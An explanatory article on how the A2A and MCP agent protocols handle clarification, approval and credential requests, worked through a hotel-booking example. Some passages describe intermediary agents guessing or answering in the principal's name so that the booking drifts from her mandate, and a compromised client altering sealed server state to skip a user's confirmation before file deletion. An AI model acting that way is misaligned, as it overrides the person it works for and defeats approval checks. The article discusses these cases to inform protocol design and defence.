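# Clarification requests in the Agent2Agent protocol and the Model Context Protocol: who answers, and what that does to the task

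## What happens when a delegated agent lacks information it needs?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes a goal in ordinary words and chooses the steps towards it, such as searching, filling in forms or calling other programs. People give tasks to agents, which can delegate parts of them to other agents. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for delegating work between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting applications that use language models to outside tools and data. Both let the software doing the work stop and ask for something it lacks.

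An agent may need such a stop because nobody who delegates a task can list every circumstance that might arise, and most people don't try. In an example from the A2A specification, a client sends the message "Book me a flight". The remote agent asks where from and where to, and the client answers "From San Francisco to New York". The example ends there, although the agent still doesn't know the date, the price limit or whether the traveller would accept a change of planes. Sensible defaults might fill some of these gaps but would be reckless for others, and the request doesn't indicate which. Economists call a contract with gaps like these incomplete.

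An agent that lacks information can choose the most likely reading and carry on, ask for clarification, refuse the work, or try and fail. A2A has a task state for each of these except guessing. An agent that asks puts its task into the "input-required" state, which pauses the work until someone upstream replies. An agent that refuses marks the task "rejected", either at the outset or later, once it has determined that it can't or won't proceed. A task that ends in an error is "failed". An agent that guesses moves the task from "working" to "completed", just as it would if it had all the information it needed, so a caller who watches only the states cannot tell a guess from an informed result. The agent may disclose the guess in the text of its output.

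None of these options is always right. A wrong guess can cost money that can't be recovered. Asking delays the task, and the person who could answer may be asleep. An agent that asked about everything would in effect hand the task back to the person who delegated it, and one that refused whenever a detail was missing would rarely finish anything.

### The two protocols

A2A's guide to its key concepts names three actors. The user, who can be "a human operator or an automated service", sets the goal. The client agent acts for the user and sends the request to the remote agent, also known as the A2A server, which does the work and returns the results. The two agents track the work through a task, which is a record with an identifier, a state, a message history and the outputs. The client agent sees little beyond this record, because A2A assumes that the remote agent is opaque. *A2A v1.0*, a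 guide for developers by Ghumare (2026), explains that the client gets none of the other agent's tools, memory or internal plan, only a published description of the agent (its "agent card"), a task identifier and the states the task passes through.

MCP has a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. It coordinates the use of the language model, enforces consent rules and handles the user's decisions about what to authorise. The host contains one or more clients, each connected to exactly one server. A server is a program that offers tools and data, and can run on the user's machine or elsewhere on the internet. Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server receives only the context it needs. The full conversation stays with the host, and one server cannot see into another.

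The two protocols share terms such as "server", which can mislead newcomers. An A2A server is an agent that takes on delegated work, while an MCP server may be just a hotel's price list with a way to query it.

A single job can easily involve both protocols. Ghumare expects that an A2A agent will call MCP servers to do its work. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a restaurant manager's agent arranges an urgent ingredient order with suppliers' agents over A2A and reads the restaurant's own stock over MCP. An agent that receives a question through one protocol may therefore have to pass it on through the other to reach anyone who knows the answer.

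Google launched A2A in April 2025. That June, the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it was taking on A2A. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations now back the protocol. The announcement also lists some live uses. Huawei, for instance, has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside individual apps. The foundation is A2A's new host, so its announcement is not a neutral survey of adoption, but it does show that chains of agents are in use outside the laboratory.

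MCP came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Since 17 August 2026, both protocols have belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Techzine's *Google transfers A2A to the Agentic AI Foundation* describes as the organisation within the Linux Foundation that manages open infrastructure for agents. AlgeriaTech dates the foundation's launch to December 2025, and the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) counts 247 member organisations by the following August. Maintainers steer MCP day to day. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, its two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), describe core maintainers who divide up the priority areas, along with working groups that sort the proposals for change in their own fields. The two protocols still have separate specifications and different ways of asking a question.

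### A hotel booking

Maria is going to a conference and tells her assistant to book a hotel near the venue for under 200 euros. The assistant does not deal with hotels, so it delegates the job over A2A to a travel company's booking agent. The booking agent finds a hotel that suits the dates and location and calls that hotel's MCP server. The server returns two offers for the same room, one at 180 euros non-refundable and the other at 215 euros refundable. Maria has not said whether she would give up refundability to stay under the limit.

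Maria set her limit before she knew what flexibility would cost, and she may have assumed she could cancel, so her instructions may not settle the choice. An agent could still reasonably book the cheaper room, because it is the only offer under 200 euros and booking it contradicts nothing she said.

Her chance of cancelling matters a good deal. With the non-refundable room she pays 180 euros whatever happens. With the refundable one she pays 215 euros if she travels and nothing if she doesn't, so if *p* is the probability that she cancels, her expected cost is 215 × (1 − *p*). That falls below 180 once *p* is greater than 35/215, or about 16 percent. If her talk is already on the programme, the cheap room is probably the better buy. If she is still waiting for a visa, it may well not be. (The sum leaves out everything except money, including the possibility that her employer will not reimburse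 a euro above 200.)

Booking at 215 euros instead would be harder to justify, because the agent would break her stated limit to satisfy a wish she hadn't expressed.

In this example, Maria is the *principal*, the person the agents work for and whose wishes define the work. Her *mandate* is what she asked for and the limits she set on how the agents may do it. The *delegation chain* runs from her through the assistant and the booking agent to the hotel's server. *Upstream* means towards Maria, and *downstream* means towards the server. A *clarification request* is a message in which a downstream agent or tool asks upstream for information it needs. An *intermediary* is an agent between the principal and the party that asks, and it can pass the question upstream or answer it itself. If the hotel's server asks about refundability, the booking agent and the assistant are both intermediaries,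 but if the booking agent asks, only the assistant is.

A2A's "user" differs slightly from a principal. The user can be an automated service, so an agent that has traced a request back to its user may not have found a person.

*Mandate drift* is a growing difference between what the principal authorised and what the agents down the chain carry out. Neither specification uses the term. Drift can happen without malice or any single large error. Suppose the assistant changes "under 200 euros" to "around 200 euros" when it writes up the job for the booking agent. The booking agent then assumes that a business traveller wants to be able to cancel, and books the cancellable room at 215 euros. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but Maria never authorised the resulting booking.

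### Information, approval and credentials

The question about refundability is a request for information, because the booking agent lacks Maria's preference. Two other requests could halt the same booking at almost the same moment and can look much like this one on a screen. The booking agent might request Maria's approval before committing her money, and the hotel might request her card details.

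An MCP server can ask the user a question through a feature called elicitation, which uses a form for ordinary information. The user can enter text or a number, answer yes or no, or choose from a list, so the hotel could offer Maria its two rates as a menu.

Asking for approval differs from asking for missing information because the action is already fully specified and only needs permission. MCP handles approval mainly on the host's side. Its tools are "model-controlled", meaning the language model can discover and call them by itself, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. The recommendation is a "SHOULD", so developers may depart from it when they have good reason.

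The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) says that a server must not use a form to ask for credentials, which are secrets such as passwords, access tokens and card numbers that give access to an account or authorise a payment. The server must instead direct the user to a web page, so that the secret goes straight to the server without passing through the client or the language model. A form can still ask for an email address.

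A2A has a second paused state, "auth-required". In the early version 0.2.1 of the A2A specification, this state meant that the agent needed additional credentials. Version 1.0 defines it more broadly. Its examples of what an agent may need include an access token for calling another service and human approval before a destructive action, and it uses "credential" for whatever represents the approved authorisation. A caller who sees "auth-required" therefore cannot tell from the state alone whether the agent needs a token or a person's consent. The accompanying message has to explain which, and the specification requires such a message unless the two sides have settled the details some other way.

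MCP doesn't strictly separate requests for information from requests for approval either. A form can contain a yes-or-no field, so a server could present "Shall I book this room?" to the user as if it were another request for data.

Confusing these requests can cause problems because answering one does not answer the others. Once Maria has entered her card on the hotel's page, the hotel can charge her either 180 or 215 euros, but it still doesn't know which she wants. If she clicks "approve" on a booking for 180 euros and the prompt doesn't mention that the room is non-refundable, she has consented to a payment without being asked to choose between the two options.

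These kinds of information also differ in how easily an intermediary can fake them. An agent can't invent a working card number, but any language model can write "the guest prefers the non-refundable rate", and the recipient can't tell from the sentence whether Maria said so. Approval can be as easy to fake as a preference if the receiving system accepts a plain "yes", but it is much harder to fake if the system requires proof.

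In the hotel example, the facts needed for a good answer are split between the two ends of the chain. Maria knows how likely she is to cancel, but she has not seen the offers. The hotel's server has the offers, but MCP is designed to keep the wider conversation from it. The booking agent has both prices, but only the information about Maria that the assistant passed on. The assistant has her actual words, and perhaps her calendar and past bookings, but it has no information that there is a choice to make unless the booking agent sends it.

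Either agent could answer within seconds, while Maria may be on a train with her phone off. Her absence is not unusual. Soria Parra and Delimarsky note that MCP authorisation assumes a person approving access in a browser, but more and more callers are agents acting for a user who isn't present. Who should choose between the 180-euro room and the 215-euro one, and who does in practice?

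## How does an A2A agent ask its caller a question?

The booking agent has two hotel rates and hasn't been told which to prefer. Through A2A, it can ask only the client that called it, which here is Maria's assistant. How the agent asks depends on whether it has already opened a task.

An A2A agent that hasn't yet created a task can ask a question in an ordinary message. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, a guide on the protocol's official site, describes agents that negotiate the scope of the work this way before they commit to it. Such a message has no task state, so the caller's software must interpret the text to recognize the question. The message may also leave no lasting record, because the A2A specification lets an agent omit from a task's history any messages that came before the task.

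Once a task exists, the agent can change the task's state to "input-required", attach a message with the question, and wait. A program can recognise this state without interpreting prose, so this is the more dependable route for a question that comes up midway, such as the one about refundability.

### The states of a task

An A2A task is a state machine, and the remote agent moves it from one state to another as the work proceeds. Version 1.0 has eight states, plus a placeholder for a task whose state is unknown.

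| State | Group | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| submitted | active | The agent has acknowledged the task |
| working | active | The agent is processing the task |
| input-required | interrupted | The agent needs more input |
| auth-required | interrupted | The agent needs a credential or an authorisation |
| completed | terminal | The work finished successfully |
| failed | terminal | The work ended in an error |
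| canceled | terminal | A cancellation ended the work early |
| rejected | terminal | The agent decided not to do the work |

"Interrupted" and "terminal" are the specification's own terms, while "active" is just a convenient label for the two states that remain.

Once a task reaches a terminal state, it stays there, and the agent must answer any further message to it with an error. One of the reasons the A2A Project gives for this rule is that each task then has a clean mapping from inputs to outputs. A later change goes into a new task, which can share a "context identifier" with the old one so that the agent can treat both as parts of the same conversation.

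If the booking agent guesses, books the 180-euro room and marks the task "completed", the assistant can't reopen the task to correct the guess. It would have to start a new one, and Maria would already have a non-refundable room. If the agent asks instead, the task is interrupted but still open, so a correction takes one more message.

The specification has no table of permitted state transitions and does not limit how often an agent may pause. The booking agent could therefore ask about refundability, resume, and then pause again to ask about breakfast.

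### One exchange, step by step

The assistant begins by sending a message. In the JSON format that A2A uses over the web, the body of the request might look like this:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Book a hotel near the venue for under 200 euros."}
    ]
  }
}
```

The sender makes up the message identifier. There is no task identifier yet, because only the remote agent may create one. The booking agent opens a task, looks for rooms, finds the two offers and pauses. Its response contains the whole task:

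```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-77",
    "contextId": "ctx-12",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "m-2",
        "taskId": "task-77",
        "contextId": "ctx-12",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [
          {"text": "Same room: 180 euros non-refundable, or 215 refundable. Which one?"},
          {"data": {"offers": [
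            {"id": "A", "eur": 180, "refundable": false},
            {"id": "B", "eur": 215, "refundable": true}
          ]}}
        ]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

By default the assistant's call "blocks", meaning it stays open until the task reaches an interrupted or terminal state. The question therefore arrives as the response to the original request, perhaps a minute after the assistant sent it.

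The A2A specification contradicts itself on whether the send operation waits before returning. Its description of the operation requires an immediate return, but its definition of the `returnImmediately` setting makes waiting the default. The definition probably prevails, because the specification treats its file of data definitions as authoritative, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a developer reference to those definitions, includes the same setting. Either way, a careful client will check the state in the response, since a task returned as "working" may still produce a question later.

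A caller that doesn't want to hold a connection open can set `returnImmediately` to true and learn of the question in one of three ways. It can poll, asking for the task's current state every so often. It can open a stream, over which the agent sends each change as it happens. Or it can register a webhook, a web address of its own to which the agent posts updates. Streams and webhooks are optional features that an agent declares in its agent card, so polling is the only method a caller can count on.

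An A2A stream may close because the agent has a question, before the task is finished. The general rules require a stream to close when the task reaches a terminal state, but the section on A2A's plain HTTP format has it close at an interrupted state too. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, another developer reference, also describes a stream that runs until the task is interrupted or terminal. An assistant that treated a closed stream as a finished job could miss the question and leave the booking agent waiting for an answer.

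A dropped connection can have the same effect. A client that reconnects may have missed some status messages. The specification warns against relying on messages to deliver critical information, but the agent's question is itself a message. The client should be able to recover it by polling, because a task's current status can include a message, and a well-built agent will leave the question there while it waits.

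To answer, the assistant sends another message with the same task identifier:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m-3",
    "taskId": "task-77",
    "contextId": "ctx-12",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{"text": "Book the non-refundable room."}]
  }
}
```

The assistant could leave out the context identifier, since the booking agent can infer it from the task. If the assistant included one that didn't match the task, the booking agent would have to reject the message.

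The agent then resumes work. The call that delivers the answer blocks like the first one, so it may return the finished booking or another question.

The task identifier is the only standard link between the answer and the question, because a message has no field for identifying the earlier message it replies to. If the booking agent had asked about refundability and breakfast together and the assistant had replied "yes", the booking agent would have to work out what the "yes" meant. A client may also use the same task identifier to refine the job, for instance by adding a night, so the next message may not be an answer.

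Network failures add a smaller risk. If the assistant gets no response to its answer and sends it again, the booking agent may use the message identifier to recognise the duplicate, but A2A doesn't require it to.

### What a question has to contain

A2A requires very little of a message's content, which consists of one or more "parts", each holding text, the raw bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. The booking agent could add a photograph of the room or a link to the cancellation terms. In the example, it gives the offers twice, as a sentence and as data. The booking agent chose its own names for the fields in the data, such as "eur" and "refundable", so the assistant can use them only if its developers knew of them or its language model can work out what they mean.

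The core A2A protocol has no fields for an agent to specify what kind of answer it wants, which choices exist, when the answer is due or who should provide it.

An agent can't attach a standard description of a valid answer, called a schema, to its question. It can publish the types of content it accepts, such as plain text or JSON, and return an error if a reply comes in another type. If the agent accepts plain text, a plain-text reply that doesn't mention refundability still passes this check. One example in the specification does include a schema, but the client sends it, to describe the format it wants for a list of support tickets.

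A2A also has no standard way to list options. The booking agent can write its two offers into the text or the data, but the assistant doesn't have to pick one of them. A reply of "find something at 195 euros, refundable" would also be valid.

A task's status can include a timestamp recording when the task entered its current state, but it has no field for when an answer is due. If the hotel will hold the 180-euro rate only until six o'clock, the booking agent has to state that deadline in the message and rely on the assistant to act on it.

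The booking agent also cannot address its question to Maria. The message goes to the client, and no field names the person or role that should answer. Several clients may watch the same task at once, and one use the specification suggests is a team monitoring a long job. All of them would receive the question on their streams, and the protocol has no rule for which should reply or what happens if two disagree.

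An agent can move a task to input-required without asking a question. The specification requires a message with the task's status only for auth-required, so an agent that attaches nothing still complies. Omitting the question would be poor design, and the specification's own example includes one, but a client can't assume a question will always be there.

Developers can fill these gaps with extensions, additions to the protocol that an agent lists in its agent card. An extension could define a deadline or a menu of options, and the agent could reject clients that don't support it. This works between parties that have adopted the same extension, but a booking agent that serves assistants from many companies can rely only on the core protocol unless it rejects assistants that don't support the extension.

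### Who counts as the user

Every message has a `role` field. In the example, the assistant's messages have the role `ROLE_USER`, although Maria may not have seen any of them.

In the A2A specification, `ROLE_USER` means "The message is from the client to the server", and `ROLE_AGENT` marks a message in the opposite direction. According to the definition of a message, the role "identifies the sender of the message", but it can only identify the sender as the client or the server. Whatever the caller sends is labelled as coming from the user, whether the caller is an app in which a person is typing or an agent working unattended.

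A message's role also depends on the connection it is sent over. If the booking agent delegated part of its work to a third agent over A2A, its messages to that agent would carry `ROLE_USER`.

This makes the definition of the paused state harder to interpret. Input-required "indicates that the agent requires additional user input to proceed", which could mean either that a person has to supply the input or that any message with the user role will do. The specification mentions interactions with a "human in the loop" among the things A2A should support, which slightly favours the first reading.

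The looser reading fits the rules better, because the specification has the client continue by sending a new message and doesn't require it to consult anyone first. The A2A Project also describes a case in which the client seems to be the natural source of the answer. A client asks for a change to an earlier result, several results could fit the request, and the agent returns input-required to find out which one is meant. The client can identify the result because clients are expected to keep track of the latest version, so involving a person would often be unnecessary.

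A2A uses the same state for asking which of two versions of a file to use and for asking whether Maria should be able to get her money back. Only the principal should settle the second question, but the booking agent can indicate this only in the text of its message.

The booking agent can't tell from the reply either, since the text and the role can be the same whether Maria chose the room or the assistant did. It must authenticate each request, so it can identify the client, but authentication doesn't show how the client arrived at its answer. Copying the role label into the prompt of the booking agent's own language model would add a further risk, because the assistant's guess would then appear in the prompt as a user's words.

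### Why credentials have a separate state

A2A originally used input-required for missing credentials as well. According to a copy of the early documentation on the website Glama, an agent that needed more credentials during a task had to return "Input-Required" with a description of the authentication it required. The client then had to obtain the credentials "out of band", meaning outside the A2A conversation.

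One state thus covered both preferences and credentials, which need different handling. The caller has to send a preference about refundability in a message, but an access token is safer if it never appears in one. By version 0.2.1, the specification had a separate auth-required state for credentials.

The separate auth-required state must be older than version 1.0, although a table of changes from the Agentic AI Foundation lists it among the states that arrived with that version. The A2A Project's guide names both interrupted states, and its examples still call the sending operation `message/send`, which version 1.0 renamed `SendMessage`.

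In its present form, auth-required is a fallback. An agent may have its own ways of getting an authorisation, and the A2A specification mentions sending a message directly to a human as one of them. If the agent would rather leave the job to its client, it moves the task to auth-required and explains what it needs. The client can supply the authorisation itself, turn to another person, agent or service, or send a message to dispute or refuse the request. (A client that is itself an agent in the middle of a task can also pass the request on to its own caller.)

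The credential should normally reach the agent over a secure channel outside A2A. The two sides can agree to send it inside the messages instead, but this exposes it to every agent along the way. In that case, the specification recommends binding the credential to the agent that asked for it, so no other agent can use it, and encrypting anything sensitive.

The two pauses also end differently. Suppose the booking agent needs permission to charge Maria's company account, and she grants it on the company's own web page. The booking agent may carry on at once, without waiting for the assistant to send anything. The assistant might otherwise not notice that work has resumed, so it is expected to keep a stream open, register a webhook, or poll for updates.

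The specification describes no such route around the caller for input-required. The client sends the answer as a message, so the assistant controls whether Maria hears of the question, how it is worded if she does, and what goes back in her name.

### When no answer comes

A2A sets no time limit on an interrupted task. If the assistant never replies, the task can remain in input-required for as long as the booking agent stores it. The protocol doesn't require a reminder or require the agent to eventually mark the task as failed.

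If the booking agent gets no answer, it may not be able to tell why. With a webhook, it must try to deliver each update at least once but may give up after repeated failures, so the question might never have arrived. If delivery succeeds, the assistant's web server acknowledges it, but that doesn't show that a person has read the question, or even that the assistant's language model has received it.

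The A2A specification lets agents set their own policies for discarding old conversational contexts, and recommends that they document when they do so. It also allows for tasks to expire or be deleted by the agent. If the caller answers a question after that, it gets a "task not found" error, the same error it would get if it had sent the wrong task identifier.

A booking agent that stopped waiting for an answer could also choose a rate itself and continue. No rule expressly forbids this, but it would fit poorly with the definition of input-required, since the agent had declared that it needed input to proceed. The task would then end as "completed", as it would after any other guess.

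Waiting for Maria's answer is also risky, because pausing the task doesn't reserve the room, and the cheaper offer may be gone by the time she replies. The booking agent would then have to ask again with new prices or book something she hadn't chosen.

The assistant can also ask the booking agent to cancel the task. The agent must try, but it may not succeed if the work has already finished or can no longer be stopped. If the cancellation succeeds, the task becomes "canceled", and sending Maria's late answer to it would produce an error. The assistant would need to open a new task to use her answer.

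The specification doesn't require an agent to reverse anything it did before a task was canceled. While the booking agent is waiting to hear about refundability, it has presumably booked nothing, so there is little to reverse. But if it had already paid a deposit for an airport transfer as part of the same task, the "canceled" state wouldn't show whether Maria was getting that money back.

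## How does an MCP server ask the user a question?

An MCP server, like an A2A agent, can send a question only to the program that called it. An MCP server uses elicitation to request information from the user through that program, the client, whereas A2A doesn't specify who should answer. The MCP server can also attach a description of a valid answer, but core A2A has no field for one.

Suppose Maria's assistant connects to the hotel's MCP server directly instead of through a booking agent. The assistant is then the host, and Maria reads what it shows on her screen.

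MCP names each revision of its specification by date, and three of them have shaped elicitation.

| Revision | What a server can ask for | How the question reaches the client | Core duties to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-06-18 | Ordinary information, through a form | The server sends its own request and waits | SHOULD |
| 2025-11-25 | The same, plus secrets and payments through a web page | Mostly as before | MUST |
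| 2026-07-28 | The same | The server returns the question as a result, and the client repeats the call | MUST |

### Forms

A form request has a `message`, which explains to the user why the server needs the information, and a `requestedSchema`, which describes the fields. A text field can have a maximum length or a format such as an email address or a date, and a number can have upper and lower limits. The Model Context Protocol keeps the schema flat, meaning that fields can't contain other fields, to keep forms simple for clients to display. To ask for each guest's name and diet, the hotel would need separate fields such as "guest 1 name" and "guest 1 diet".

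A schema makes the answer more precise but narrower. Maria can only pick one of the two rates unless the hotel adds a text box to its form, whereas an A2A caller can reply with a different proposal. As in A2A, any deadline has to go in the message.

Any field can have a default value. The first revision showed one only for yes-or-no fields. The Model Context Protocol revision of November 2025 extended defaults to every type and recommended that clients that support them pre-fill the form. This saves typing but lets the server influence the answer. If the hotel preselects the non-refundable rate and Maria presses "Submit" without reading, the hotel receives the same response as if she had considered it carefully and agreed, because no field records whether she chose the rate or left the default in place.

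The client's response contains one of three actions:

- `accept` means that the user submitted the form, and the response includes the data.
- `decline` means that the user explicitly refused, for example by clicking "No".
- `cancel` means that the user dismissed the question without choosing, for example by closing the window or pressing Escape.

The specification suggests that a server might offer alternatives after a decline and ask again later after a cancel. A decline is a decision, so if Maria declines both rates, the hotel learns that she wants neither. The hotel learns much less from a cancel, since the specification's examples of a cancel include a browser that failed to load, in which case Maria may never have seen the question. Servers must handle both outcomes, but their developers decide how.

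### What the client owes the user

In the first revision, the Model Context Protocol recommended, with the keyword SHOULD, that applications make clear which server is asking, let users review and change their answers before sending them, and provide clear ways to decline and cancel. The November 2025 revision changed all three from SHOULD to MUST, so developers can no longer depart from them, even for good reason. It also added a requirement that clients display a web page's domain and get the user's consent before opening the page. The July 2026 revision kept all four requirements.

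The stronger wording requires a client to let Maria review an answer, but in all three revisions a client only SHOULD "implement user approval controls". The protocol prescribes no particular interface, so what she sees on her screen is largely up to the client.

The two 2025 revisions recommended that clients limit how often a server may ask. The 2026 revision drops this recommendation, probably because servers can no longer ask whenever they like. According to the May announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server may now ask only while it is processing a request from the client, which earlier versions only recommended. Every question therefore traces back to something the user "(or their agent) started". When an agent is working on the user's behalf, the user may not have been aware of the call that prompted the question.

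A client must also declare on each request whether it supports forms, web pages or both, and a server must not send a kind of question the client hasn't declared. If a client declares neither, the hotel can't use elicitation, so it has to refuse the booking, guess, or return the two offers as an ordinary result.

### Web pages for secrets

The first revision banned servers from asking for sensitive information through elicitation but offered no other way to collect it. A proposal by Barbettini and Dawson (2025), *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions*, led to the second mode. They argued that without a standard method, servers would use workarounds or insecure practices, such as asking for access keys in a form.

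A form is the wrong place for a secret because everything the user types passes through the client. A card number could end up in the client's logs or in the text that the language model reads, and the model could then repeat it in a later call to another tool. A client that handled card data would have to meet PCI, the card industry's security standard, and Barbettini and Dawson did not want to impose that on every chat assistant. They also considered servers that need access to the user's account with another company. If the client obtained the access token for that account and handed it to the server, the server would be passing on a token that belonged to someone else, which MCP's security rules forbid.

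In URL mode, the server sends a message and a web address. The client must show Maria the full address and get her explicit consent before opening it. It must not fetch the page in advance, and must open it in a way that prevents the client and the model from inspecting what she types. Her card number then goes from her browser to the hotel. The hotel must check that the person who opens the page is the one it meant to ask.

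When Maria agrees to open the hotel's payment page, the client sends back `"action": "accept"` with no data. This means only that she consented to open the page, and she may still leave it without paying. A developer who treats "accept" as proof of payment will confirm rooms that haven't been paid for.

The hotel runs the payment page, so it can tell whether she paid, but the client has to find out. In the November 2025 revision, the server could notify the client when the user had finished, using an identifier for that question. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists both the notification and the identifier as removed. The client now repeats its original call, and the server either completes it or asks again. Barbettini and Dawson had already rejected making the server wait, because a payment or a login can take minutes and some users abandon it.

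URL mode keeps the secret from the client, but the client still receives the link first, and Maria won't see the link unless the client shows it to her.

### Why servers stopped calling the client

Until July 2026, a server that needed an answer during a call sent the client its own request and kept the call open while it waited. This works well enough when the server is a single program on the user's own machine. A hotel's server on the internet is more likely to run as several identical copies, called instances, behind a load balancer that passes each incoming request to any of them.

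Roth and McCaffrey (2026), in *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the proposal behind the current design, describe what goes wrong when instance A receives the call, sends its question over an open connection, and waits. The user's answer arrives as a separate request, and the load balancer may send it to instance B, which did not send the question. The operator can connect all the instances to a shared database, but that is expensive and adds another component that can fail. Alternatively, the load balancer can return each client to the same instance, but this spreads the work unevenly, and the call is lost if that instance goes down. Either way, instance A has to keep the tool in memory until the user replies, which Roth and McCaffrey point out could take days or months, or never happen.

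They give these costs as the reason why many remote servers had barely adopted elicitation, or couldn't, though they offer no figures. One company's account does fit. In the announcement of the July release by the Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, explains that its MCP server keeps no state between requests and so couldn't easily support elicitation. With the new design, its tools can check with the user before they create a project that costs money or run a query that would delete data. (This is an endorsement in a launch announcement, and it describes a plan.)

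### The 2026 pattern, step by step

In the current design, the server ends the call early and returns its question as the result, instead of calling the client as it did before. The client then makes the same call again with the answer attached. MCP calls this a multi round-trip request.

The assistant begins by calling the hotel's booking tool. (Each request must also carry some metadata, such as the protocol version, which these examples leave out.)

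```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_room",
    "arguments": {"checkIn": "2026-11-09", "nights": 1}
  }
}
```

The hotel's server finds two rates and needs a choice:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "choose_rate": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
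        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "This room has two rates. Which would you like?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "rate": {
                "type": "string",
                "oneOf": [
                  {"const": "A", "title": "180 euros, non-refundable"},
                  {"const": "B", "title": "215 euros, refundable"}
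                ]
              }
            },
            "required": ["rate"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "sealed-string-from-the-hotel"
  }
}
```

The server made up the name `choose_rate` to label the question. The `requestState` is a string in which the server can store whatever it needs to continue, such as the offers it found. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires the client to return this string unchanged and not try to read it.

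The first call is now over, so if Maria never answers, the hotel's server has no open connection to close and no paused task to clean up.

Suppose she picks the refundable rate. It is above the limit she gave her assistant, but it's her limit, so she may change it. The client repeats the call:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_room",
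    "arguments": {"checkIn": "2026-11-09", "nights": 1},
    "inputResponses": {
      "choose_rate": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": {"rate": "B"}
      }
    },
    "requestState": "sealed-string-from-the-hotel"
  }
}
```

The tool and its arguments are the same as before, but the `id` is new, because the protocol treats this as an independent request. Any instance of the hotel's server can handle it, since the request contains everything needed to continue. The server books the room and returns a result of type `complete`.

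The answer carries the same label as the question. If the hotel had asked about the rate and breakfast together, it would have received two labelled answers, without the ambiguity of a single "yes" over A2A. If the client leaves out an answer the server needs, the server should ask for it again instead of returning an error.

A server can also ask in several rounds. Roth and McCaffrey describe a tool for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for tracking software projects. A client asks the tool to mark a bug as resolved. The project's rules require a reason, so the server asks for one, and the user chooses "Duplicate". Another rule then requires a link to the original bug. The server puts the first answer into `requestState` and asks the second question, so it has both answers when the third call arrives without storing anything between calls.

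No rule limits the number of rounds, but the client in the official Python toolkit has a default limit of ten, after which the call fails, according to the Model Context Protocol's guide *Multi-round-trip requests*.

A server may also return `input_required` when it has no question. An overloaded server may return only a `requestState`, which passes its unfinished work to the client. The client can then repeat the call immediately, and another server instance may continue the work.

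### Tampering and replay

The client holds `requestState` between the two calls, so a malicious or compromised client could alter it, for example by changing 215 euros to 15 in the state from the hotel's server. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a server that asks for confirmation before it deletes files. Its state records that the operation is at step one and names three files. If a client changes the step to two and substitutes a different file, the server continues as if the user had already agreed.

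Servers must therefore treat the returned string as if an attacker had written it. If the string can affect what the server permits, opens or does, the server must protect it with a cryptographic check that reveals any change, and must reject any string that fails the check. Base64 encoding alone, a common way to write data as plain characters, does not prevent tampering, because anyone can decode, edit and re-encode the state.

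Even an unaltered string can do damage if someone replays it, meaning they send it again later or with a different call. The specification recommends that the server seal three more things into the string and check them when it returns: the authenticated user, a short expiry time, and a fingerprint of the original call. The hotel would then reject the string it issued for Maria's one-night stay if someone else sent it, or if she sent it with a request for a week in the penthouse.

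The high-level server in the Python toolkit does all this by default, but its default settings can make legitimate calls fail. Each string expires after 600 seconds unless the developer changes the limit. If Maria answers an hour later, the server will reject the string, and the client will have to start the booking again. The default encryption key also exists only inside one running process, so an operator with several instances has to give them a shared key. Otherwise, a repeated call that reaches a different instance will fail.

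When the toolkit builds the question itself, it also ties each answer to the question's exact wording. If the non-refundable rate has risen from 180 to 190 euros by the time Maria's answer arrives, and the price is part of the question, the server asks again instead of applying her answer to an offer she never saw. That is the right outcome for her, but the guide warns developers against building questions from live prices, because a price that changes on every round would make the server keep asking until the client gave up.

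None of this protects Maria's answer. The seal covers what the server wrote, and the client supplies the answer.

### Doing the work only once

Repeating a call risks repeating the server's work. Under the old design, a tool's code could stop at the question and continue from the same line when the answer came. Under the new one, as Körbächer points out, the code runs again from the top. If the hotel's tool charges a 50-euro deposit and then asks which rate Maria wants, the second call will charge another 50 euros.

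The simplest remedy is for the server to ask before doing anything that is hard to undo. If it can't, it can record in `requestState` which steps it has completed and skip them the next time.

The checks described above don't prevent a double booking. Suppose the hotel books the room on the second call, but the connection breaks before the result reaches the client. The Model Context Protocol now requires the client to resend a request lost in this way as a new request. The repeated request would contain the same valid string and the same answer. If it arrived before the string expired, it would pass every check, and the hotel would book Maria a second room.

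According to the specification, its protections against replay don't make a string single-use, so a server that needs to accept a string at most once must enforce that itself. Körbächer suggests putting a unique identifier in the string and keeping a record of the identifiers already used. So the hotel can ask its question without storing anything, but it needs a lasting record to avoid booking twice.

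### Asking the user and asking the model

A server can use the same `inputRequests` list for elicitation, which asks the user for input, and sampling, which asks the client's language model for a response. The Model Context Protocol gives an example in which the server asks the user for a GitHub username and the model for the capital of France.

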